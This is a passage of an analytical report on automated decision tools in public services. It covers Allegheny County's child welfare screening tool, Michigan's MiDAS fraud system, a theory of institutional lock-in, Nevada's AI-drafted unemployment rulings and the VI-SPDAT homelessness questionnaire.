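| Gap in actual decisions with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

Here a decision to investigate counts as accurate if the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report, and a decision not to investigate counts as accurate if neither happened. But an investigation can lead to foster care, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the tool or the staff was more accurate.

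In interviews, workers said the tool overestimated the risk for families who had used many public services, and they tried to correct for this. Several also took into account that people report Black families too readily. But workers did not override high scores more often for Black children. In the original data, they declined to investigate about 31 percent of the Black children and about 35 percent of the white children with scores of 15 or more.

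The gap shrank largely because more Black children had high scores. Based on the totals in the original data, the gap would have been about 5 points, rather than the actual 9, if staff had overridden scores at the same average rates for both groups. Frequent overrides narrow a gap in the scores even if nobody is trying to correct for bias. However, these score bands are broad, and Black children may have had higher scores within each band.

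Rittenhouse and colleagues reject the comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compare decisions made before and after August 2016 and find that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points from 10.9. Among families with the same score, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4.

The two findings are compatible. Cheng and her co-authors compare staff using the tool with the score alone, and Rittenhouse and her co-authors compare staff using the tool with staff working without it. Staff and tool together could produce a smaller gap than either would separately.

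The studies support different views of overrides, however. In the 2026 study, the racial gap fell most among families with scores of 18 or more, by 6 points, or about 65 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of this to the default, which they think limits human bias. By this account, making high scores harder to override made decisions fairer. They also found that racial gaps varied less between individual screeners after the tool arrived.

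The researchers estimate that the gap in removals from home fell by 1.7 points, about half the earlier gap, although the estimate is statistically weak. Both groups had a smaller share of cases in which staff declined to investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. But among the highest-scoring families, the county also carried out more investigations that did not lead to foster care. The researchers argue that these families may still have benefited from services.

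Two of the study's three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county on other projects. The study's results depend on the period and method. The overall racial gap narrowed sharply at first and then widened again, though not to its original size, while the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. In the corrected data from the earlier dispute, which cover a shorter period, the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool.

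A default may not be necessary to reduce disparities. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills at another agency, randomized some workers' access to a score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4 percent of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny County.

### Pressure to agree with the score

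In the 2021 interviews, some staff said they had followed the default against their own judgment. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode it. Workers did not know of any official limit, but in some months they felt they had exceeded an unspoken one. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

Each override also required a written explanation. The tool's designers wanted this to make staff stop and think, and to let them report errors. Workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it often explained why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

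These accounts point more to the burden of overriding the score than to automation bias, because the workers still disagreed with the score when they followed it. The 13 interviews are too few to show how often this happened. Workers also faced pressure not to follow the score. Investigators complained about unnecessary cases, and one screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more investigators if staff always followed the tool.

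The county told workers little about how the score worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. Some tried to find out by running the tool without a relative and then adding the relative back. One worker avoided entering too many types of allegation if they would raise the score unfairly. As in Virginia and Poland, it is hard to say whether this was input adjustment.

Workers and managers also disagreed about what the decision should depend on. Many workers focused on whether a child was safe now, but the score estimated what might happen over two years. A worker could therefore accept the prediction and still see no reason to investigate.

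### The county's reply and the evaluations

The county maintains that the tool informs staff and never makes the decision. In a 2018 interview quoted by Kawakami and colleagues, a deputy director said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and described getting them to trust the score as "a process". The deputy director was treating their resistance as a lack of trust, but some workers objected to basing the decision on long-term risk at all.

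The county commissioned an independent evaluation from the Stanford researchers Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, who published it in 2019. They found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. The tool did not reduce the number of investigations. Racial disparities in investigation rates fell, but disparities in accuracy may have grown. The evaluation followed cases for only 17 months, which limited its ability to detect small effects.

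Critics disputed whether smaller disparities were an improvement. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019) objected on its blog that the gap in opened cases had narrowed because the county opened more cases on white families. Rittenhouse's later results also suggest that the tool added high-risk white families to the pool of investigations. Rittenhouse and coauthors regard that as finding children whom staff had previously missed, while the coalition sees it as more intrusion.

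Families have little chance to challenge a score. The Associated Press article *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* describes a lawyer for parents who worries about fighting an algorithm she cannot see. She said many people do not know the county uses it, and that families should have access to everything in their files.

### Has oversight kept the system from hardening?

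In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) cites the tool as an exception to a general shift from supporting people toward controlling them. He argues that human oversight before the decision prevented this shift, and that published override data show the oversight is real.

The override rates from 2016 to 2018 give Dedyaev some support, because they show that supervisors did not approve every default. But he gives no figure of his own, and those rates cover less than two of the nine years he describes. They may not have stayed the same, since workers in 2021 believed they disagreed less than before. Counting overrides can also discourage them, as the monthly meetings apparently did.

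His description of the oversight fits most calls, where a supervisor considers the score along with everything else, but it fits the highest-scoring cases less well. In the corrected data, about 26 percent of children fell into the mandatory group, for whom the tool set a default before the supervisor decided.

Dedyaev's assessment of the tool is mixed. He notes that families still cannot appeal and are still the ones harmed by mistaken investigations. Official evaluations, an academic audit, a national news investigation and federal civil rights scrutiny changed none of the six institutional features he tracked. He coded these features by himself, which makes his judgments harder to check.

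The county has revised the model several times, for example by removing data on public benefits and adding the type of allegation, which workers had asked for, but it has kept the default for high scores throughout. This might be a sign of lock-in if the county kept the default because changing course would be difficult. The county may instead believe that the default protects children, which is plausible given the evidence of benefits in the 2026 study.

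### Repair work at another agency

Override rates also don't measure the work that staff do to keep an algorithm usable. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it into algorithms. When the algorithms worked badly, they disrupted the agency's procedures and made decisions less consistent.

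Working under time pressure and with limited resources, caseworkers responded with what Saxena and Guha call *repair work*, extra labor to get procedures and decisions back on track. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool draws most of its data from existing records, and a worker who distrusts a mid-range score can rely on other information instead.

Caseworkers who quietly fix a system's faults could contribute to lock-in by hiding those faults from managers, who may then have little reason to replace the system. The agency also used a simpler tool that led to better outcomes for families, but it had to invest heavily in supporting the tool's use.

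### The tool in 2025 and 2026

Allegheny County was apparently still using the tool in mid-2026. In an article published that July, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it in the present tense and say the third version, introduced in July 2019, is the latest. Their data end in September 2019, so they do not show how staff have used the tool since then.

Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped similar models from private companies after brief trials, and Oregon stopped using its algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. Allegheny County would probably find its tool harder to remove after a decade of use, because some screeners have never worked without a score. But screeners still research each call before running the tool, so the county has kept much of the skill it would need to work without it.

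## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that could issue fraud findings without any employee looking at the case. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Supervisors in Allegheny County could override their tool's default, and often did, but in Michigan's fully automated cases a finding took effect without anyone's approval, and the accused person had to get it overturned.

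The agency stopped MiDAS's automatic fraud findings after 22 months, although Dedyaev says the system took one decision to switch on and nine years to switch off. The agency was still using MiDAS for other fraud work in 2022, and it took until 2024 to settle the claims for compensation.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Before MiDAS, auditors had criticized the agency for catching too few mistakes and too little fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that these had cost an estimated $260 million during the Great Recession. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and that a state document described it as designed to run without human intervention.

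The process began when a claimant's report did not match an employer's. Benefits depend on weekly earnings, but the agency often had only an employer's total for a three-month quarter. It divided that total by the number of weeks in the quarter and treated the result as the claimant's weekly wage.

Suppose someone earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully claims $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the whole quarter, the earnings are $600 a week, so the person appears to have done seven weeks of undeclared work and received $2,100 in benefits they were not entitled to.

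MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and find out whether any false statement was intentional, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later told auditors. The appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a related federal case, set out the plaintiffs' account of what followed. People had ten days to answer. If they missed the deadline, or their answers failed the software's rules, MiDAS recorded fraud, ended their benefits and added a penalty that was usually four times the disputed amount. In the example, that would be $8,400 on top of the $2,100.

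Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch in wage records cannot establish. Only the questionnaire covered intent, and the system treated a failure to respond as an admission. But people had other reasons for not responding. One man told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and decided the matter by default. MiDAS also reopened cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. People who had stopped claiming years earlier were probably less likely to watch for the agency's letters.

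The agency collected the money by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages (Michigan Public's *Judge poised to approve Michigan unemployment glitch settlement* (2023)). People had a right to appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified those it accused, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

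### Human review and the error rate

Employees took part in some of the fraud findings. The state reviewed these separately from the ones MiDAS had made alone, and comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of how much the employees helped.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that the state found errors in 93 percent of those it had reviewed by then. This first review covered cases without human involvement. The agency then turned to about 28,000 findings in which an employee had been involved. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it said it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent.

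Employees may have filtered out some false accusations or worked on cases with better evidence, but the review still reversed almost half of the findings they handled. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had relied on quarterly averages, so a person checking the case often started from the same faulty figure as the software.

A reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed averages, so the agency reversed cases that relied on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often did not do. Some people who had been working probably benefited, but the agency had accused everyone in these cases without the evidence it needed.

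The totals vary between accounts. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the completed review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people and reversed 85 percent of the accusations. That percentage probably applies only to the cases MiDAS decided alone. If employees were involved in 28,000 of the cases and 47.5 percent of those were wrong, the overall reversal rate could be at most 77 percent, even if every other finding was wrong.

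Around the time of the launch, the agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, according to press accounts. This left fewer people to check cases, and they also had old cases to clear. Old cases made up 33 percent of the agency's workload and were more complicated than new ones, according to a September 2014 report by the consultancy CSG, quoted in Government Technology.

When an agency cuts staff in this way, it creates a system-level obstacle to abandoning the software. Managers can return to manual decisions at short notice while experienced staff remain. After those staff leave, the agency has to recruit and train replacements first, and it may already have built the salary savings into its budget. However, an agency with too few investigators can make fewer fraud findings, although it cannot simply process fewer claims. This may be one reason Michigan could stop the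 automatic findings despite the cuts.

### Stopping, compensating and replacing

In spring 2015, the United Auto Workers, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and seven people whom the agency had wrongly accused of fraud filed a federal lawsuit, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2017). The case became known as *Zynda*. On August 7, 2015, MiDAS stopped making fraud findings without human involvement.

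The settlement followed in early 2017. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency said the agreement "codifies practices" it had adopted after August 2015. The legislature also changed the law to require an employee to examine the facts independently, so a mismatch identified by a computer is no longer enough for a fraud finding in Michigan. The agency had already stopped making automatic findings, but the settlement and the law made it harder to resume them.

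The agency stopped the practice 18 months before the settlement and almost seven years before the main court ruling, so the dates do not support Dedyaev's claim that only nine years of outside intervention stopped it. Outside pressure probably contributed, since the lawsuit was already under way when the agency stopped.

That ruling came in a second case, which Grant Bauserman and two other claimants brought in 2015, saying the state had taken their money without due process. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court considered whether people could recover money from the state for a violation of Michigan's constitution. The court held that in most circumstances they could, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*.

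The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only a fraction of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused qualified. The settlement was limited to those from whom the state began collecting money on or after March 9, 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan announces court approval of the Bauserman UIA false fraud*, 2023). More than 3,000 people shared it, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

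In 2017, the agency also began refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These refunds were separate from the later settlement.

The agency still relied extensively on MiDAS during the pandemic, although people now made the fraud decisions. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit counted 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of those open cases.

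By then, MiDAS, which had produced too many fraud findings in 2014, was also preventing staff from making some that might have been justified. In its 2023 reply to auditors, the agency said that on claims under the federal pandemic program, MiDAS could handle fraud only for certain issues, such as unreported pay. It had no function for claimants who submitted false documents to qualify for the program, and it could not impose the penalties for that kind of fraud.

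In November 2022, the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency expected to have the new system running two years after the contract was final.

| Change | Date | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Ending automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | An agency decision, with a federal lawsuit pending |
| Preventing their return | 2017 | A settlement and new legislation |
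| Returning money | From 2017 | A review of 62,784 cases and $20.8 million |
| Compensating people for the lack of due process | January 2024 | More than eight years of litigation and $20 million |
| Replacing MiDAS | Contract awarded November 2022 | $78 million and an expected two years of work |

The compensation is not evidence of lock-in, because the state would have owed it for past harm even if switching off the automatic findings had cost nothing. The price of the replacement is better evidence, because the agency would have to pay it to leave MiDAS regardless of how it had treated people. However, some of the $78 million pays for improvements that any agency with a ten-year-old system might want.

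Disputes over repayment continued after the automatic findings ended. In 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers over the agency's repayment demands during the pandemic, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025).

### Dedyaev's institutional ratchet

Dedyaev uses Michigan to support a general theory of how welfare systems change. He observes that the same system can both support people and control them. To tell which function dominates, he looks at who bears the loss when the system wrongly flags someone. In a supportive system, the state bears it, for instance by helping a person who would have managed without help. In a controlling system, the flagged person loses benefits or owes a penalty.

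Dedyaev argues that ordinary politics pushes systems toward control. An agency can count the money it recovered and the violations it found in time for the next budget, but it is much harder to count evictions or hungry weeks that never happened. Officials therefore get more credit for control, and they expand it. Software makes this expansion harder to soften, because caseworkers can no longer make exceptions to a rule built into the system, and a statute may then give that rule legal force. Reversing the expansion requires a court, a legislature or a scandal. Dedyaev calls this an *institutional ratchet* and bases the idea on Pierson's account of path dependence.

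He tests the theory on six cases.

| System | Change Dedyaev reports |
|---|---|
| New York, unemployment fraud detection | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Moved toward control, followed by a partial reversal |
| Illinois, Medicaid managed care | The law increasingly tied patients to automatically assigned health plans |
| Allegheny County, child welfare screening | No change in either direction |
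| Washington State, support for young people leaving foster care | The legislature twice strengthened support |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | No move toward control |

At two or three points in time for each system, he coded six features: how far the system's actual function matched its stated one, its legal status, the quality of appeals, the place of human oversight, the main measure of performance, and who bore the consequences of false positives. The 14 points in time across all systems gave 84 codings, based on 52 documents.

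Dedyaev, the only coder, sets out his rules, but nobody else applied them to the same documents to check whether they would get the same results. This matters most for features that require interpretation, such as whether a right of appeal is "effective" or "merely formal".

He also chose each case because it illustrated part of the mechanism, so the sample cannot show how often systems move toward control. He acknowledges that more documents exist where there has been a public fight, and quiet improvements may leave little trace. To argue that crises do not explain the pattern, he mistakenly compares Michigan with New York as two systems that "emerged from the pandemic crisis", but MiDAS began in 2013, before the pandemic.

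Michigan is Dedyaev's only full case of a reversal. He states in advance that his claim about reversals would fail if an agency used regular management to undo a move toward control, at a cost similar to that of the original move. The decision of August 2015 comes close to this. It was hardly routine, since a lawsuit was pending, but it did not require nine years or a supreme court ruling. The theory fits the later events better, since the agency paid compensation only after long litigation. Dedyaev also finds that the reforms did not turn MiDAS into a supportive system. The agency kept its power to penalize people, under tighter rules, and claimants still bore part of the cost of errors.

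### Washington State and Los Angeles County

Washington's system identifies young people who may become homeless when they leave foster care. The legislature strengthened the system's supportive purpose with laws in 2018 and 2022, the second of which added funding. Dedyaev describes both laws as fairly cheap and as products of the ordinary legislative process.

These laws make it doubtful that change always takes exceptional force. Dedyaev fits Washington into the theory by counting legislation as outside intervention, but if two ordinary laws in four years count as exceptional, the theory would be hard to disprove. His better answer is that Washington was reinforcing existing support, not undoing control. If so, the case still changes the theory, because it shows that a statute can lock in help as well as punishment. In Illinois, by contrast, the law treats a Medicaid patient's silence as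 consent to an automatically assigned health plan, and the choice becomes fixed after 90 days.

Los Angeles County had good reasons to move toward control. Its program uses data from several agencies to predict who may become homeless. California spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising, so the field was under political and financial pressure. Yet none of the six features moved toward control in four years.

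Dedyaev gives four reasons. The system imposes no penalties, so when it flags someone by mistake, the county offers help that the person did not need. Staff use their judgment before any decision instead of checking one afterward. No law ties a person's entitlements to the prediction. And the county has let outside researchers test the program experimentally, although they had not published the main results when Dedyaev wrote, and he marks the related codings as preliminary.

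The first reason is incomplete because a person whom the model wrongly passes over may become homeless, and the county does not bear that harm. Dedyaev treats appeals as not applicable because the system takes nothing away from anyone. But where help is scarce, someone who never receives an offer could reasonably want to appeal.

In light of these cases, Dedyaev narrows his claim about the ratchet from welfare AI in general to systems that impose sanctions, have little oversight before the decision and become more deeply embedded in law. Michigan's system in 2014 had the first two features. The third is harder to find there, since the legislature mainly responded by restricting what the software could decide.

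### Savings that nobody could check

Dedyaev's claim about savings depends mostly on New York. The state's labor department introduced its fraud detection tool as an emergency measure in 2020 and later made it permanent. It also extended the tool to a fund for workers who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits. The department says it has prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data needed to assess it.

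A figure for prevented fraud can easily include money that the state owed to honest people. Suppose an agency blocks 1,000 claims worth $10,000 each and announces that it has prevented $10 million in fraud. If 300 of the claims were genuine, the agency prevented $7 million in fraud and withheld $3 million in benefits. The announced total would be the same if all 1,000 claims were genuine. Stricter rules would raise the total by blocking more claims, whether or not they caught more fraud.

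Such a figure protects the system in budget debates because a legislator who wants to replace it seems to be giving up billions, while the accounts omit the cost to wrongly blocked claimants. New York's audit was critical but could not force a change, and a bill on the issue passed the Assembly but never received a Senate vote. The department may have had other reasons for keeping the system, such as a real threat from organized fraud, so the case does not show that the figure alone kept it in place. In Michigan, according to Dedyaev, officials presented the growth of the fund that received fraud penalties as an achievement. Payments from falsely accused people also added to that fund.

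Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used nearly the same shortcut as MiDAS. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and raised a debt when the average did not match what the person had reported each fortnight. The government's 2015 budget included more than A$1 billion in expected savings from the scheme, but Robodebt ended up costing the government more than it saved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme went ahead even though officials had received legal advice before the launch that such averaging was unlawful without new legislation. Once a budget includes expected savings, ending the scheme leaves a gap that somebody has to fill or explain.

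### Drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada has begun to use a language model in unemployment appeals. A human official, called a referee, still holds a hearing and is responsible for the ruling, but now starts from a complete draft written by the model. MiDAS, by contrast, issued decisions on its own.

The hearing takes place on Zoom. The Google system reads the transcript and the case documents, looks up the relevant law, and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

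An investigation helps find faults in the software, but it also makes disagreement more noticeable than agreement. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who often rejects drafts becomes "the bottleneck". He gives no evidence from referees, so this is a prediction about their incentives.

The referees have an important advantage over most people who review an algorithm's output, because they conducted the hearing and could form an opinion from the testimony before seeing the draft. But they may forget some of the testimony if the draft arrives long after the hearing, and having heard it does not help them notice that the draft cites the wrong statute.

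How much the referee contributes depends on how long the check takes, and officials have given different figures. In mid-2024, the agency's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, said that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write a decision, while the AI could produce one in five minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). In May 2025, he said that the draft took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five (Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). By March 2026, a spokesperson said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*).

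Hearings can last up to five hours, so a referee with three to five minutes could not reread the transcript and would have to rely on memory. Thirty minutes is more realistic and would still save a lot of time on a decision that takes three hours to write. But Stanfield also said that a very simple decision takes only about 15 minutes to write by hand. In those cases, a careful check could take longer than writing the decision without AI. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory".

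The agency also claimed success publicly before anyone outside it could check the claim, as had happened in New York. *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), an entry for a 2025 award, listed decision times "reduced by up to 75%" among the project's results. Route Fifty had likewise described the faster process as already in operation. Yet in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals and would begin using it in the coming weeks. The earlier figures may have come from those tests.

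The contract requires that state workers judge the draft correct in at least nine out of ten cases, and the agency wants to do somewhat better. If the system only just meets the standard, 100 of every 1,000 drafts will be wrong, and referees should change the outcome or reasoning in about that many. An override rate of 2 percent would mean either the system was much more accurate than required or referees were missing most of its errors. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to use all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems.

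An error that the referee misses can be hard to correct later. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a court reviewing the case cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the draft contains an invented fact and the referee signs it, the claimant may not be able to get the ruling overturned.

There is already some reason to ask whether Nevada could easily give up the tool. The agency wanted it because of a backlog that exceeded 40,000 appeals when Sewell took over in 2023. The backlog had fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, long before the tool was in use, but the agency continued with the project. The total cost was $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent $1.1 million by March 2026. It may simply have wanted faster decisions and some protection against the next recession, as Stanfield said. The agency is also capable of abandoning a project,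 since it dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices when the benefits fell short.

Changes in skills and staffing could gradually make it harder for the agency to stop using the system. Stanfield expects referees to do less legal research, and the agency promotes the system as a training tool for new staff. A referee who has learned the law mainly by checking drafts may struggle to write a ruling without one.

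The effect on staffing could be larger. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 appeals a month and each referee has 150 working hours for them. At three hours per appeal, it needs 20 referees. If the draft and a 30-minute check cut that to 35 minutes, it needs four. If it let the other 16 go, it would have to find and train 16 specialists before it could return to the old method. Nevada has presented the tool as a way to help referees, who are hard to recruit, and has not announced any such cuts.

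Lyle (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* that the agency had begun using the system for appeals by September 2026. The agency does not need claimants' consent to put their appeals through the system. Nobody had yet reviewed how often the system made mistakes or how often referees failed to step in when they should have. State senator Dina Neal wants an audit of those cases, and lawmakers plan to consider rules for government use of AI in the session that begins on February 1, 2027.

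## The homelessness questionnaire its makers stopped supporting

The Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a questionnaire whose score helps homeless services in the United States, Canada and Australia decide who should get scarce housing first. It was free to download and no contract kept anyone using it, whereas Michigan had to buy a new system to get rid of MiDAS. In December 2020, the consultancy that developed the questionnaire, OrgCode, called for an end to it, but some communities were still using it years later.

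### From answers to a place in line

OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions released the VI-SPDAT in 2013, during a national campaign to house 100,000 people. The questionnaire built on an earlier index of the risk of dying prematurely while homeless. The version for single adults has 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing history, risks, daily life and health.

An adverse answer generally adds 1 point, and the total can reach 17 in Los Angeles. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) reproduces part of the form, which gives a point to anyone who sleeps somewhere other than a shelter, transitional housing or a "safe haven". The simplified example below scores an invented man using that rule, along with questions listed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026).

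| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Sleeps in his car | 1 |
| Has legal problems that make it hard to rent | 1 |
| Became homeless after a relationship broke down | 1 |
| Cannot take care of basic needs such as bathing | 1 |
| Has a physical disability that limits where he can live | 1 |
| Says that trauma led to his homelessness | 1 |
| Expects that drinking will make it hard to keep housing | 1 |
| Total | 7 |

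The score falls into one of three bands:

- 0 to 3: support services, but usually no subsidized housing.
- 4 to 7: assessment for rapid re-housing, which helps with the rent for a limited time.
- 8 or more: assessment for permanent supportive housing, which combines a permanent subsidy with intensive services.

The man would reach the top band if he also admitted to sharing needles or exchanging sex for money. Staff often asked such questions the first time they met someone, according to interviews in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the final report of a Los Angeles research project. A person who did not yet trust the interviewer could therefore miss out on a better kind of housing.

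OrgCode meant the score bands to show who needed a fuller assessment, but many communities treated them as decisions. Santa Clara County (2018) told service providers that the survey identified the best type of housing help for each household. Los Angeles used the scores to rank people in a queue, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). Two studies of homeless young people, summarized by CESTTRR, found that placements closely followed the bands, but a study in Travis County, Texas, found no association between scores and selection for housing.

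Staff in Los Angeles could also depart from the scores. Local policy prioritized people who scored 8 or more for permanent supportive housing, but of all the people who entered it between July 2019 and June 2020, 14 percent had no score and 5 percent had scored 7 or less. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) explains that a caseworker and the person matching clients to housing could agree in a case conference that a score misrepresented someone's vulnerability. Caseworkers did not have to make that argument for clients with high scores.

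Another option was to raise the score. One provider told CESTTRR that when its staff wanted to help a client score higher, they would explain the questions in advance and schedule a new interview. This might produce more honest answers, or it might be a way of adjusting the answers to get a higher score. Brown and colleagues, who studied repeat assessments in a Midwestern community, suspected that some staff misreported answers to get clients housed.

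### How well the scores worked

Brown and colleagues examined records for 1,495 adults assessed between 2014 and 2016. People's scores varied considerably between interviews, and higher scores did not significantly predict a return to homeless services within two years. In North Carolina, Thomas and colleagues compared the answers of 197 chronically homeless adults with established measures of trauma, health and substance use, and found only weak correlations. The evidence is better for the youth version. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) cites a study in which scores on that version did predict who would return to homelessness.

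The largest test comes from Los Angeles, where CESTTRR linked 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people to county records for the following two years. The researchers looked for adverse events such as emergency hospital visits, mental health crises, jail bookings, substance use diagnoses and deaths. The VI-SPDAT would score a person who had such an event higher than a person who did not about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A statistical model that also used people's earlier contacts with county services did so 83 percent of the time.

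Among people in Los Angeles who later had an adverse event, Black and Latino people tended to get lower scores than white people. By the project's measure, the tool failed to identify as vulnerable about 54% of the white people in this group, 60% of the Black people and 57% of the Latino people. Because adverse events include jail bookings, the comparison partly depends on whom the police arrest.

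*CES Racial Equity Analysis* (Wilkey and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State, also found that people of color were less likely than white people to get a high score, in this case by 32 percent. White people were more likely to report several of the problems that earned points, including substance use and sleeping on the streets. The study could not show whether people of color had fewer needs or the questionnaire missed their needs, but the Los Angeles records make the second explanation more plausible.

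Lower scores did not necessarily lead to fewer housing placements. From 2016 to 2018, Black people made up 51 percent of those placed in permanent supportive housing in Los Angeles, a larger share than they made up of high scorers at any threshold the project examined. Eligibility rules, clients' preferences or staff judgment may have offset the gap in scores, but the researchers had no data on those factors.

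### OrgCode's announcement

OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right*, published in December 2020, proposed that the field spend a couple of years creating a replacement focused on equity. In a later statement, OrgCode explained that communities had used the tool however they wanted despite its advice and training, and that few had adopted the improved third version released that spring. It also thought arguments about the tool were distracting people from housing the homeless. It had stopped supporting the first two versions and would support the third only until 2022.

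OrgCode accepted that it had not designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind. But it objected that researchers were blaming a "Decision Assistance Tool" for decisions that communities had made using the tool alone. This is a fair reply to complaints about how communities allocated housing, but it does not explain why scores varied between interviews or why they did so little to identify vulnerable people, which was the tool's purpose.

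OrgCode had considered ending the tool in 2019 and early 2020, but advisers warned that this could destabilize services. In the December announcement, OrgCode still recommended that communities keep using the tool during the transition, because the system "may come to a grinding halt" if they stopped too quickly. This is unusually direct testimony, from a developer that wanted people to stop using its product, that abandoning a tool can disrupt the whole system.

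The warning may have been too pessimistic for some places. HUD's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* reports that King County, Washington, stopped relying on the VI-SPDAT to prioritize people in October 2020 and removed it in March 2022. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that Allegheny County also replaced it, after finding in 2018 that the scores did not significantly predict a return to homeless services. Allegheny had an advantage over most communities because it already had the linked records used in its child welfare tool.

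### Why communities kept using it

Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the regional bodies it funds to operate a "centralized or coordinated assessment system" that gives people an initial, comprehensive assessment of their needs. HUD also expects them to use a standardized process and prioritize the most vulnerable. It does not prescribe a tool, but CESTTRR notes that the VI-SPDAT was the only one HUD cited for this purpose. A community could drop the questionnaire without breaking the rule as long as it had another way to assess people.

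Many communities had chosen the VI-SPDAT because it was free, neighboring communities used it and their data systems already included it. Many organizations had adapted to the same score, as happened with credit scores in mortgage lending. One data system's help page, *VI-SPDAT Status Report*, links to instructions for enrolling clients in a VI-SPDAT program, assessing them and referring them to a shared queue. Staff who use that system would have to rebuild or relearn each step to switch to another questionnaire.

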